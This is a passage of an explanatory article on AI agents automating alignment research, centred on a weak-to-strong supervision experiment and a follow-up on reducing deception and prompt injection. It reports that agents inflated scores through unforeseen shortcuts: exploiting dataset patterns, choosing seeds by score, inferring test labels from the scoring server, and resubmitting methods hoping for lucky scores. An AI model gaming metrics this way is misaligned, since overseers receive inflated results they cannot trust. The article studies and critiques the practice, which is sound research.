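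This method varies the weight of the strong model's prediction from pair to pair, whereas OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss gives it the same weight on every question. It has no protection against mistakes that the two models share. If the strong model gives a wrong reply a probability of 0.70 and a supervisor with an estimated accuracy of 60% chooses the same reply, the corrected probability rises to 0.78.

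### New datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to two other tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the methods' settings but not to add or remove parts.

The best method carried over to both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Its code score was half its chat score, but still about double the best human-tuned result on code. Another high-scoring method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, which testing only on chat and mathematics would not have revealed. It relied heavily on answers the student gave before training, and these were much less accurate on code.

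The researchers also tried the corrected-label method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, using data about which chat replies were more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account says it used the one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore gives no direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

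Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model, whose preferences between replies in the production data were too weak to correct many labels, as in the third row of the table. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only had it choose between the letters A and B. Its preferences might have been clearer if it had reasoned before choosing, but they have not tested this. A single attempt with one method is little evidence for or against the agents' ideas in general, though the failure fits the team's observation that these ideas tend to rely on features of the particular models and data on which the agents found them.

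### Higher scores without better supervision

PGR is meant to measure how much a student learns from a weak supervisor, but it depends only on the accuracy of the submitted predictions, so anything that makes them more accurate raises it, whether or not the student learned from the supervisor. The agents found several such shortcuts. The researchers had not foreseen any of them and disqualified the entries that used them.

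Some shortcuts came from the datasets. On mathematics, the most common proposed answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On code, the researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answer. The agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models' programs were more often correct. They also ran programs against tests. Testing uses neither the supervisor's labels nor the student's knowledge, so the resulting score is no evidence about weak-to-strong training, even though testing is a sensible way to check a program.

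Other shortcuts used the scoring server. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the highest-scoring student, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also inferred the correct labels of some test items from how the score changed when they changed their predictions. Both practices let information about the test answers into the method, even though the answers never left the server.

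Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these practices only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but continued the same practices.

#### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution tests

On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests. The mathematics test used problems from a different source, the AIME competition, and the code test used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. A shortcut could still work after either change. For example, if the most common answer is usually right for ordinary practice problems, it may well be right for competition problems too.

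An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new inputs. Waterbirds could be built to meet this condition because its designers knew about the background shortcut, but those who designed the mathematics test did not know that the agents would count answers.

For this reason Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat data, which they considered harder to exploit, and kept the other two datasets for testing transfer. The score of 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing than a high score from a search on mathematics, because a method developed on chat preferences could not adapt to patterns in mathematics answers. The researchers recommend searching on several domains at once and then testing the results on new datasets.

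### How much of a PGR score can be chance

Even an honest search is affected by sampling error. Suppose a student's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 1,000 items. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

Dividing this by the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling converts it into PGR. The last column of the table shows what happens if a developer tests 100 equally good students with unrelated sampling errors and reports the best score, which is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high.

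| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Standard error of PGR | Average excess in the best of 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 points | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 points | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 4 points | 0.32 | 0.79 |

With a gap of 4 points, a search that finds no real improvement could still raise measured PGR from 0.2 to about 1. The actual inflation would be smaller, because students tested on the same items share part of their sampling error. Choosing seeds by their score deliberately inflates PGR in the same way.

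The table treats the supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies as known, but these are also measured on a limited test. With a supervisor at 78%, a student at 80% and a ceiling at 82%, PGR is 0.5. If the ceiling model happens to score 81%, the same student has a PGR of 0.67.

Averaging PGR over several datasets can make the problem worse. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) warns that a similar ratio can become arbitrarily large when its two reference scores are close, and it averages the scores before computing the ratio. Suppose a student gains 10 points on a dataset with a gap of 20 and loses 3 points on another with a gap of 1. Its PGRs are 0.5 and −3, which average −1.25. Its PGR computed from the average scores is 7/21, or 0.33.

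Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The result on mathematics is further evidence against chance. But small differences between the discovered methods, such as 0.78 versus 0.75, could easily be luck.

### Giving the agents less feedback

A scoring server can also reveal less information in each answer. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. After each attempt, the agents learned only whether the new model had beaten their best one so far. They did as well as or better than agents that received full scores.

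This restriction puts a mathematical bound on the overfitting, because it allows few different sequences of "improved" and "not improved". With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there is a 95% chance that every record-setting model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. If the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies are known, the resulting error in PGR could be as large as 0.24 when those accuracies are 20 points apart, and more than 1 when they are 4 points apart.

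Bertran and colleagues also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. To detect such overfitting, the team had a language model condense each method into a very short description, and a new agent rebuilt the method from that description without the validation data. The rebuilt methods no longer showed the gains from overfitting.

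These safeguards work against methods fitted to particular test items, but they would not detect a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. For example, "choose the most common answer" is a very short description, and a new agent could use it to get the same high score on fresh problems from the same source.

### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Because agents can now easily produce and try ideas, progress depends on finding metrics, data and models that agents can improve on without overfitting. Anthropic adds that the problem was unusually suitable for automation because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

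People may not be able to do this remaining work reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute cite the experiment as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric while people decide what the results mean. They argue that people can be systematically wrong when judging whether agents have improved the underlying property or only the metric. Optimisation makes this harder because it concentrates the agents' errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, much as strong selection for approval favours convincing wrong answers.

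Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than devising them would have. They expect such methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

### Several benchmarks and a hidden test

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) broadened the tests. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The experiment addressed the same weakness of relying on a single score, though it had no weak supervisor and so was not a second weak-to-strong experiment.

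For each fault, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each was the share of the distance from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a share of zero on any benchmark makes the overall score zero. The researchers also:

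- rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities;
- tested methods on a further benchmark that the agents never saw;
- tried selected methods on larger models;
- ran audits in which another AI system held conversations designed to provoke the fault.

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance.

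A separate test showed how much the additional benchmarks mattered. Agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that they had not optimised, it closed 2.0% of the distance on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

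The follow-up also again used production models, with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much better than the April trial's result, but the score came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimising for.

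Using several benchmarks did not make the top of the ranking fully trustworthy either. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception, from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The audit score, where lower is safer, fell from 8.1 for the lowest-ranked of the four to 5.4 for one near the middle, but the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly safer than the middle method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Because they audited so few methods, the researchers leave open whether the gains stop or only become too small to detect.
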